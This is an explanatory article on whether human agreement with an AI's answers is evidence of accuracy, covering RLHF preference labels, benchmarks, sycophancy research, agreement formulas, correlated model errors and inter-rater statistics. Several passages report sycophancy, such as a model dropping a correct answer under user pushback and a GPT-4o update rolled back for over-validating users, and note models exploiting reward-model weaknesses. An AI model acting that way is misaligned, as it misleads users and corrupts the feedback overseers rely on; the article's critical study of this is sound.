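# Human agreement as evidence that an AI is right

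## Where human agreement is used to check an AI

AI developers rely on people to judge their systems' output. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, people compare answers during training, approve or reject outputs before a release, supply the answers that tests count as correct, and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down once the product is in use. Each check depends on whether the model's output matches a person's judgment.

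Two judgments agree when they give the same answer for the same item, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy is the share of items on which a judgment matches the true answer. A developer can count agreement directly but needs the true answers to measure accuracy, so agreement is often used as a substitute. Whether it is a good substitute depends on why the judgments match.

### One question, from training to use

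*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, reproduces a case from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person comparing them preferred GPT-4's answer, which was also correct, since Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma in 2018.

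A preference label records which of two AI responses a rater judged better, but not why. If the responses disagree about who was president, for example, one rater may pick the correct response because they know the answer. Another rater who doesn't know could pick the same response because it is longer and sounds more careful, and the two labels would be identical.

Preference labels are the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company starts with a model that can already produce fluent text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of responses, and the company fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives every response a score r, and the gap between two scores predicts which response a rater will prefer. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the probability that a rater prefers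 response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 percent. In the last step, the company trains the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. It also penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point, because a model that drifts can exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get high scores without giving better answers.

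As Liu and colleagues point out, raters' choices can determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so no score means "true". If the two candidate answers had been Jacob Zuma and Thabo Mbeki, an earlier president, a rater who had to choose would still have picked one, and the reward model would have learned that one wrong answer is better than another.

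This work continues on current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks. Training can also reward more than approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety among the things it rewards, along with whether users like the answers.

Suppose an evaluator has to pass or fail a new model's answer to the South African question before the model is released. This improves on the preference label, which only compared two answers, because the evaluator can fail both Zuma and Mbeki. But an evaluator who does not know the answer must either look it up or go by how the response reads. At OpenAI, internal experts also talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated tests miss.

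A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Instead of having an evaluator judge each answer, it scores the AI against reference labels, the answers counted as correct. If the question is who is president, anyone can copy the reference label from a government website. For a medical scan or a student essay, the label is usually an expert's judgment. When it is, a score of 90 percent means that the model matched the experts on 90 percent of the items. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes two common substitutes for the truth: "gold labels", which often come from experts, and "silver labels", which are the majority answers of several annotators.

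The user is the last to judge the answer, and either believes "Cyril Ramaphosa" or doesn't. The company can't observe belief, only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and whether people keep using the product. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model on a small number of users, who appeared to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update on April 25. It began rolling the update back three days later because the model had become noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and fueling anger. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so the same kind of approval helped both to train the model and to justify its release.

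### Why developers ask people at all

Raters are mostly needed for questions whose answers nobody can look up, unlike the one about the presidency. Harvey and colleagues point out that a team could use true answers to find every bad label, but if it had true answers for every item, it would not need labels. When a program can verify the result, as with arithmetic or code that must pass a set of tests, developers can reward verified results without using a rater. But to check a summary of a long contract, someone would have to read the contract.

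Effort, time and money matter even where a check is possible. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which Liu and colleagues give as a main reason for collecting preferences. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and seven said that limits on time or money kept them from using experts regularly. Some answers can still be checked without an answer key. If an annotator labels a photograph of a tree as a strawberry, a reader can see that the label is wrong without knowing the species of the tree.

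Other questions have no answer key because they have no correct answer. Whether a reply should run to two words or three sentences is a matter of taste, and whether a president has governed well depends partly on values. Accuracy has no meaning for a pure question of taste, but agreement still shows how well the AI's output suits the people who were asked, so it matters who they were. In practice, fact and taste can be mixed. A single preference label for GPT-4's reply about South Africa covered both the name it gave, which was true or false, and its tone, which a reader might like or dislike. Questions about values can also have factual answers. For example, a survey can estimate the share of South Africans who approve of their president.

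### Four reasons for a match

When a question has a true answer, a person and an AI may agree because both are right. For example, a person who follows the news and a model trained on reporting from after 2018 can separately arrive at Ramaphosa as the president of South Africa. People have this case in mind when they treat agreement as confirmation.

A person and an AI may also agree because both make the same mistake. Someone who last followed South African politics in 2017 and a model whose training text mostly predates 2018 will both name Zuma as president. Relying on the same sources produces shared errors, and so does training a model on the labels of the people it is compared with. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, warns that a model may reproduce the flaws of the annotators whose labels it learned from. If those annotators then grade the model, they will give it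 credit for repeating their mistakes.

A person and an AI may also agree because the AI adjusted its answer to the person. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from that year's models. Asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, the assistant correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistant apologized and switched to India, although the user had offered no evidence and had not named another country.

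The AI can also influence the evaluator. An evaluator who is unsure about South Africa reads a confident answer, finds it plausible and marks it correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models influenced users' beliefs through emphasis and framing, even without explicitly agreeing with anything. An evaluator influenced in this way is repeating the AI's opinion, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the answer is right.

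These reasons can overlap. For example, a model that repeats whatever name the user suggests will be right whenever the user is right. Shared errors break independence, and so does adjustment in either direction. Two judges are independent if knowing that one of them erred on an item of known difficulty tells you nothing about whether the other erred. The formula for estimating accuracy from the rate of agreement depends on independence. Counting matches cannot show whether the judges are independent, because a match looks the same however it came about. Anyone who wants to use agreement as evidence therefore has to tell the four reasons apart.

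### Reliability and validity

Two thermometers from the same faulty batch read 2 degrees too high. In a room at 20 degrees, both show 22, and they will still agree tomorrow. A third thermometer from the batch would agree as well, but would add no information about the room. Melting ice would expose the fault, because its temperature is known to be 0 degrees and the thermometers would show 2.

Measurement theory, a body of work from the social sciences, distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently raters or instruments give the same judgment, and validity is whether those judgments measure what they are meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them all the same way. Averaging over more raters reduces random error because their individual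 errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't remove the error caused by a misconception they all share.

Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, yet most who managed annotation tried to reach it, partly because outsiders expect to see it before they accept the data. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but one gives an example of how pursuing agreement can make a measurement worse. A team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, such as passages that hypersexualized a woman. People in court often interrupt each other, and annotators could not tell whether an exchange that returned three times to the same claim should count once or three times. The team decided to label larger units of text, which it expected to raise agreement, so the repeated claim counted only once. As the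 researcher explained, repetition affects how listeners take in a claim, so the team had made its labels more consistent by discarding part of what it wanted to measure.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or good judgment call for correction. It is the best-known way for an AI to adjust its answer to a person. The word entered discussions of AI training through Ajeya Cotra. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), she used "sycophants" in 2021 for people who do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of the consequences. Sharma and colleagues linked the behavior to human feedback, citing, among other evidence, that raters tend to favor responses that match a user's views.

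Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, illustrate the difference with arithmetic. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, the agreement is sycophantic, but if the user says 6 and the model agrees, it is genuine. They count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion, so that they don't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. The two kinds of agreement had almost the same internal representation in the models' early layers but distinct ones by the middle layers, a difference that users can't see from the model's answers. The researchers could also increase or suppress one kind with little effect on the other.

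Genuine agreement in this sense can still be weak evidence. A model that answers 6 to a user who says 6 might have answered 5 to a user who said 5. Researchers test for this by keeping the question fixed and varying the user's stated opinion, one of the methods that *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reviews. If the model still answers 6 when the user insists on 5, its agreement with the user who says 6 carries some weight. The same review distinguishes substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts with the user's, from social sycophancy, which covers excessive praise and validation and may leave the judgment unchanged. Substantive sycophancy is the first concern when checking whether an answer is correct.

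A model may have good reason to shift toward the user's view, because the user has supplied new evidence or because the model had little basis for its first answer. Some tests count any change of position under pressure as sycophancy, whereas *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) treats conformity as varying with the model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues propose three necessary conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief; the response moves toward it; and the move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Warmth alone does not qualify, but a response that praises a plan and omits the obvious objection can, even if it contains no false statements. The third condition catches such cases, but applying it takes judgment.

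Researchers have not settled on one way to measure sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five approaches in the studies they reviewed, and none of those studies measured whether people perceive the behavior as sycophantic. Anthropic uses a broad working definition, "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and found Claude Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its earlier models. The automated judge that assigned the scores was Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of the model under test.

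## How to calculate what an agreement is worth

### Two judges who err independently

Suppose an evaluator and an AI answer the same 100 yes/no questions. The evaluator is right on 80 and the AI on 90, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The AI should be right on 90 percent of the 80 questions the evaluator got right, or 72, and wrong on 10 percent of the 20 the evaluator got wrong, or 2. So they should agree on 74 questions, and 72 of those 74 shared answers, or 97.3 percent, should be right.

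If a is the person's accuracy and b is the AI's, the agreement rate A is

A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use the same formula to show that raw agreement understates a good adviser's accuracy. Here the AI is right 90 percent of the time but matches the evaluator only 74 percent of the time, because a fallible evaluator disagrees with some correct answers. Solving for b corrects for this:

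b = (A + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

With A = 0.74 and a = 0.8, that is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9. A developer who knows the evaluator's accuracy can therefore estimate the AI's accuracy without an answer key for these 100 questions.

The estimate depends heavily on *a*, the evaluator's accuracy. If *a* is 90 percent, the same 74 percent agreement means that the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If *a* is 75 percent, it means that the AI is right 98 percent of the time. The developer has to measure *a* separately, for example on questions with known answers.

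Dividing by 2a − 1 also magnifies chance variation in the agreement rate. On 100 questions, an agreement rate of 74 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, which becomes 7 points in the estimate of b. For an evaluator who is right only 60 percent of the time, the standard error of b is about 25 points, too large for the estimate to be very useful. At a = 0.5, the divisor is zero. An evaluator who flips a coin agrees with any AI half the time, whether the AI is always right or always wrong, so the agreement rate can't be used to estimate b.

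Real questions vary in difficulty, which can distort the result even without copying. Suppose both judges are always right on 50 easy questions, while on 50 hard ones the evaluator is right 60 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent. Their overall accuracies are still 80 and 90 percent, but they now agree on 78 percent of the questions, and the formula gives 97 percent for the AI's accuracy instead of 90. Applying the formula to the easy and hard questions separately gives the correct answer.

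### When the AI copies

Now suppose the AI repeats the person's answer on a share c of the questions and answers the rest independently with accuracy b. The agreement rate becomes

A = c + (1 − c)(ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

and the AI's overall accuracy becomes ca + (1 − c)b. If the AI copies on half the questions, agreement rises from 74 to 87 percent while the AI's accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent. Only 87.4 percent of the agreed answers are right, down from 97.3 percent.

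Before anyone sees the AI's answer, the odds that the person is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. An agreement multiplies these odds by the chance that the AI agrees when the person is right, divided by the chance that it agrees when the person is wrong. If the AI answers independently, it agrees with 90 percent of the person's right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, so the factor is 9 and the odds become 36 to 1. If it copies the person half the time, it agrees with 95 percent of the right answers and 55 percent of the wrong ones, so the factor is only about 1.7. If it always copies, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

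| Share copied (c) | Agreement | AI's accuracy | Agreed answers that are right | Odds multiplied by | AI accuracy estimated by assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 90% | 97.3% | 9 | 90% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 88% | 92.9% | 3.3 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 87% | 85% | 87.4% | 1.7 | 111.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 1 | 133.3% |

The last two estimates are impossible, which suggests a check. Under independence, agreement cannot exceed the evaluator's accuracy if that accuracy is above 50 percent. Even a perfect AI agrees with the evaluator only when the evaluator is right, so with a = 0.8 the highest possible agreement rate is 80 percent. If the observed rate is higher by more than chance variation could explain, the AI is copying the evaluator, the evaluator is deferring to the AI, or they share errors. The check assumes that the evaluator does better than chance at every level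 of difficulty, because trick questions that most people and most models get wrong can also push agreement above the limit.

An AI may be copying even if its agreement rate is below the limit. With 20 percent copying, agreement is 79.2 percent, just under the limit, and the formula makes an AI with 88 percent accuracy look almost perfect. An AI that copies on 48 percent of the questions and flips a coin on the rest could also produce the original 74 percent agreement, though it would be right only 64 percent of the time. One agreement rate isn't enough to calculate both b and c, so estimating c requires a different test, such as varying the user's stated opinion.

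If the evaluator instead copies the AI's answer on half the questions, agreement is again 87 percent, but now 93.1 percent of the agreed answers are right because the AI is more accurate than the evaluator. The evaluator's approval still adds little evidence, since it multiplies the odds that the AI is right by 1.5, whereas an independent evaluator's approval would multiply them by 4.

Shared errors can have a similar effect without any copying. Suppose the evaluator and the AI are still right on 80 and 90 questions, but the evaluator is also wrong on all 10 questions the AI gets wrong. They then agree on 90 questions and are both wrong on 10 of them. Pescetelli and Yeung warn that people who judge advisers by agreement will overrate those who share their mistakes.

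### Ten agreements in a row

A user who doesn't know b may try to infer it from experience. Suppose the user is right 80 percent of the time and a chatbot agrees with them ten times in a row. An independent chatbot with 90 percent accuracy would agree all ten times with probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and one that flipped a coin would do so about 0.1 percent of the time. The run is therefore evidence for the accurate chatbot over the coin-flipper, by about 50 to 1.

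But a chatbot that always agrees would produce the run every time, so the ten matches favor it over the accurate one by about 20 to 1. They also favor it over a perfect chatbot by about 9 to 1, because a perfect chatbot would be expected to contradict this user on two questions in ten. Suppose the user first gave the accurate chatbot a 90 percent chance and each of the others 5 percent. After ten agreements, the user should give the one that always agrees a 53 percent chance. One disagreement would rule it out, but would not rule out a chatbot that nearly always agrees.

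### More than two answers

When a question has several wrong answers, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree. If s is the probability that two wrong answers match, the agreement rate under independence is

A = ab + s(1 − a)(1 − b)

For yes/no questions, s is 1. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, s is 1/3. The evaluator and the AI from the first example would then agree on 72.7 percent of the questions, and 99.1 percent of the agreed answers would be right. If they had to name one of a hundred equally likely cities, a match would be almost conclusive evidence that they were right. Bovens and Hartmann, two philosophers, discuss a related effect as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in their chapter *Testimony* (2003). When several independent witnesses give the same unlikely report, that report can deserve more confidence than a likelier one.

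But errors are rarely spread evenly. Most people who are wrong about South Africa's president will name a former president rather than a random citizen. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If a person and an AI matched that often when both were wrong, 97.6 percent of their agreed answers would be right, barely more than with yes/no questions. The study compared models only with one another, so the figure for a person and a model could differ.

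### Many raters

Developers often ask several raters and take the majority answer. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this method in 1785. His jury theorem applies to voters who choose between two options, err independently and are each right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, adding voters two at a time (to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent. Three raters with 80 percent accuracy produce a correct majority 89.6 percent of the time, and eleven do so 98.8 percent. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used the model to argue that wider participation leads to better decisions.

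A panel of independent raters helps someone testing an AI because it raises a. Replacing one rater with the majority vote of three cuts the standard error of b on 100 questions from about 7 points to 5.

Panels with the same average accuracy can differ in how often their majority is right. Three independent raters who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 78.4 percent of the time. *More, better or different?* (2024) describes a panel with the same average in which two members are always right and the third is right 10 percent of the time, so the majority is always right.

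Independence matters more. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons why votes may be correlated. To see the effect, score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The n votes then vary as much as a smaller number of independent votes:

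effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r = 0.3, ten raters are worth 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7 independent votes. A hundred raters are worth about 3.3, which is close to 1/r, the limit for any number of raters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) combines this formula with a normal approximation to estimate how often a majority is right. For ten raters who are each 80 percent accurate, this gives about 99 percent if they are independent and 89 percent if r = 0.3. These percentages are rough, especially with so few effective votes.

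Copying is one source of this correlation. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) takes models in which voters sometimes follow an opinion leader and translates the leader's influence into correlations. In a simple version, each rater follows the leader on a share c of the questions, chosen independently of the other raters, and answers the rest on their own with the same accuracy as the leader. The correlation between two raters is then c², so raters who follow the leader 55 percent of the time have a correlation of about 0.3, even if they never speak to each other.

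In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from 2024 and 2025. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8 percent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right about 99.98 percent of the time. Differences in question difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the majority's shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the questions.

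This test counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings. But Kohli also found only about two effective votes on a task with fixed correct answers, in which the models chose the better of two responses. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, as each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies. For ten human annotators, Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That estimate uses pooled labels and so treats the annotators as interchangeable, which means it can't show whether particular people tended to make the same mistakes.

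Other tests found the same pattern. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.77, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated. None of these figures is the correlation between a person and a model, which a developer would have to measure for the people and the model in question.

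### The philosophers' witnesses

Philosophers have used the example of witnesses to a crime to debate the value of agreement. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story can become practically certain, provided that each witness has some credibility alone. Laurence BonJour rejected that condition in 1985. He thought enough agreement among truly independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report deserved any credit. If BonJour were right, agreement could give people reason to trust a group of sources without any prior reason to trust any of them.

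Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, agrees with Lewis on this point and proves it. In his example, Helen says that Robert, a robbery suspect, has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Their reports are independent if each witness responds directly only to the fact they report. Once we know whether Robert has a gun, Peter's report should not change how likely Helen is to say he has one. Before we know, it may well make her more likely to say so. If Peter is somewhat reliable, his report makes it more likely that Robert is a criminal, and therefore that he has a gun and that Helen will report it. Independent judges can therefore agree often because both are responding to the truth.

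Olsson then supposes that neither report alone changes the probability of its claim, and proves that the two together don't change the probability that both claims are true. The odds calculation gives the same result for a yes/no question. A witness who is right half the time multiplies the odds by 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so ten such witnesses also leave the odds unchanged. Olsson also cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's result that witnesses who merely copy others add nothing.

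BonJour's view is more plausible if the listener is unsure how reliable the witnesses are. As with the chatbot, a run of agreements can then be evidence that the witnesses are accurate rather than guessing. *Coherence and Reliability*, a Lund University thesis, argues that coherence among reports is connected to the reliability of the witnesses rather than to the truth of what they report. But BonJour's claim still fails, because a listener who thinks the witnesses may be accurate, and at worst are guessing, already gives each report some credibility, which is all that Lewis required.

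Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, show how quickly weak reports can add up. They compare how likely a witness is to report a claim when it is false with how likely the witness is to report it when it is true, and call the ratio x. If n independent witnesses all report a claim with an initial probability of h, their formula reduces to

h / (h + (1 − h)xⁿ)

Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and each witness is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false (x = 0.5). Five matching reports raise its probability to 78 percent, and ten raise it to 99 percent. If each witness is equally likely to report it whether it is true or false (x = 1), the probability stays at 10 percent however many witnesses report it.

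They describe how witnesses can lose their independence by agreeing on a story beforehand or by all relying on the same observation. In a murder case, one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket. Two others saw only the jacket, but infer that the weapon was a kitchen knife and that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The three reports fit together well, but they are all based on the same jacket. An evaluator and an AI that both rely on the same encyclopedia article are in a similar position, even if neither has seen the other's answer.

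Olsson disagrees with Bovens and Hartmann about how much can be said in general about stories that only partly match, as when one witness says Steve did it and another says it was Steve, Martin or David. Bovens and Hartmann offer a way to rank stories by coherence, though it leaves some pairs unranked, and they argue that a more coherent story deserves more confidence if other factors are equal. Olsson doubts that any measure of coherence can guarantee this. He also rejects Lewis's suggestion that enough agreement can establish that a story is highly probable even when we don't know how credible the witnesses were to begin with. The formula for b has the same limitation, since 74 percent agreement could mean an accuracy of 80, 90 or 98 percent, depending on a.

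### Judging a source by your own beliefs

A user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not know how accurate the chatbot or their own opinions are, but they can still compare the two. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) begins with a case of this kind. Anna believes that vaccines do not cause autism, and she sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that they do. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less and also to take the claim slightly more seriously.

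Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, supports both changes. In a simple model by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Suppose a listener gives each possibility a 50 percent chance and thinks a claim is 10 percent likely. If the source asserts the claim, the listener's belief in it should rise to 25 percent and the probability that the source is reliable should fall to 17 percent. Trust falls because a reliable source would assert the claim only if it were true, which the listener considers unlikely, whereas a random source would assert it half the time. If the listener had thought the claim 90 percent likely, trust in the source would have risen to 64 percent.

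The best argument for judging a source by whether it fits your beliefs is that, if those beliefs are better than guesses, a mismatch is evidence against the source. You may also have no other way to judge it. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) points out that a court may hear a witness only once, about an event that can't be repeated. Experiments suggest that people do use their own beliefs to judge sources.

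The method works less well when it is used repeatedly. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who began with no opinion about a claim and moderate trust in a source, then received ten reports about the claim from that source. Those who revised their trust after each report ended up about as accurate as those who kept it fixed. Neither group discovered that a source was usually wrong, even in a model by Olsson that allows for sources that consistently report the opposite of the truth. A listener with some initial trust believes the first false reports, and later false reports seem to confirm that the source is reliable. Knowing how often claims of this kind were true helped listeners judge the source, but errors remained common with unreliable sources.

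The calculation does not test later reports independently, because the listener judges them by a belief that already partly reflects what the source said. The final result can also depend on the order in which the reports arrive. A full Bayesian calculation avoids this by considering all the reports together. But Merdes and colleagues note that its conclusion about the claim depends on the listener's initial trust in the source, not the revised trust. They conclude that neither calculation solves the problem of establishing a source's reliability from nothing.

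Communication can increase polarization when people revise how much they trust their sources. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) simulated networks of 50 people who received evidence and shared their conclusions. The people who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first. But when the evidence was right only 66 percent of the time, people with fixed trust later overtook them on average, because some of the networks that revised trust settled into opposing camps. Once people consider a source more likely wrong than right, they treat its disagreement as support for their own view. In the 2024 simulations, people who never communicated became polarized if they revised their trust in this way, but not if they kept it fixed. Communication increased the polarization, especially in larger networks. The simulated people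 treated their sources as independent even when those sources had been talking to each other, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

The method is especially weak against a chatbot that copies its user. Every match raises the user's trust in the chatbot and may also make the user more confident in the original opinion, although the match is no evidence that the opinion is right. Merdes and colleagues contrast judging a source by beliefs with judging it by outcomes, as when researchers compare pregnancy test results with who turns out to be pregnant. Suppose the user from the earlier example checks ten of the chatbot's answers against the truth, and all ten are right. That result is about 357 times as likely from a chatbot with 90 percent accuracy as from a coin-flipper, and about 3 times as likely as from a chatbot that always copies the user. Ten agreements, by contrast,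 were 20 times as likely from the copier as from the accurate chatbot.

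## How to measure and interpret disagreement among annotators

To use the formula for an AI's accuracy, a developer needs an estimate of how accurate the human annotators are. Often the annotators give different answers to the same question and the developer has no answer key to show which is right. The pattern of their disagreement can still show how noisy the labels are, and sometimes why.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

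Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but raters who approve nearly everything will agree often even if they pay no attention. Suppose two raters each approve 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 88. Their verdicts must then look like this:

| | Rater 2 approves | Rater 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 approves | 84 | 6 | 90 |
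| Rater 1 rejects | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If both raters had picked their 90 approvals at random, they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the outputs and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so chance alone gives 82 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that raters could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

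A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa is low here because the raters disagree about what to reject. The second rater rejected only 4 of the 10 outputs that the first rejected. For a developer who wants to catch bad outputs, this disagreement matters more than the 88 percent overall agreement. If each rater had approved half of the outputs, the same 88 percent would have given a kappa of 0.76.

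Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use a remembered preference, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because annotators accepting pairs at those rates would agree that often by chance. The low kappa doesn't mean that the annotators were careless, because the pairs included almost nothing to reject. For the same reason, the result doesn't show whether they would agree about a bad pair.

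In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset of judgments on how AI agents handle private information, annotators agreed 78.4 percent of the time on whether a response leaked something (kappa 0.558) and 75.8 percent of the time on whether it left out something it should have included (kappa 0.120). *PrivacyAlign* attributes the low kappa for omissions largely to the base rate, since annotators marked only 16.5 percent of responses as omitting anything. At that rate, annotators would agree about 72 percent of the time by chance. But the same figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, another marked it only about 27 percent of the time, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which responses omitted something.

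On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's alpha can also take the size of a gap into account, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

To find the expected disagreement, researchers pool all the labels and pair them at random. In the example above, the 200 labels consist of 180 approvals and 20 rejections, so a random pair differs 18.1 percent of the time. The raters differed on 12 percent of the outputs, so alpha is 1 − 0.12 / 0.181 = 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

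Papers often describe these values in words. *PrivacyAlign*, for example, calls 0.606 "substantial" and 0.120 "slight". These words follow a convention that doesn't depend on what the labels are for, so a "substantial" kappa may be too low for medical diagnoses and higher than necessary for jokes.

### How noise limits a score

Annotators don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of cases. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one response much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

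Suppose each person has a settled preference and records it correctly with probability q each time. Two answers from the same person then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. An AI that predicted everyone's settled preference perfectly would match only 80 percent of the labels on average, so a score of 80 percent against noisy labels could be the best achievable on average. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten people and ignores ties.

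A majority vote cancels some of this noise, so it is easier for a model to match than one person's label. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with one another 56.0 percent of the time (alpha 0.118), yet a model matched their majority 72.0 percent of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the model judged better than the people did. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns of the same problem when a model is compared with the average of two experts. A fairer test compares both the model and one person with the rest of the group.

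If an AI's errors are independent of the raters' slips, researchers can correct the AI's score for noise with the previous section's formula for b, replacing A with the share of labels the AI matches and a with q. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences. The repeat rate for strong preferences was 73.9 percent, which gives a q of about 0.85 and a corrected score of about 83 percent.

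Correcting for noise does not make the labels valid. Suppose all the raters believe Jacob Zuma is still the president of South Africa but sometimes click the wrong button. The correction removes the effect of the wrong clicks, so an AI that always answers "Zuma" gets a corrected score of 100 percent.

### How often raters agree

Raters of AI output agree almost always on some tasks and little more often than chance would predict on others. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work, three experts graded each of 50 AI-produced deliverables against a list of criteria. Pairs of experts agreed 99.8 percent of the time. Each criterion stated the expected value, the tolerance or the property to look for, so the experts mostly had to compare the work with a stated answer. They would probably have agreed even where a criterion was wrong. Agreement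 was somewhat lower in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people judged whether a response violated a given rule and agreed on 88.9 percent of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76.

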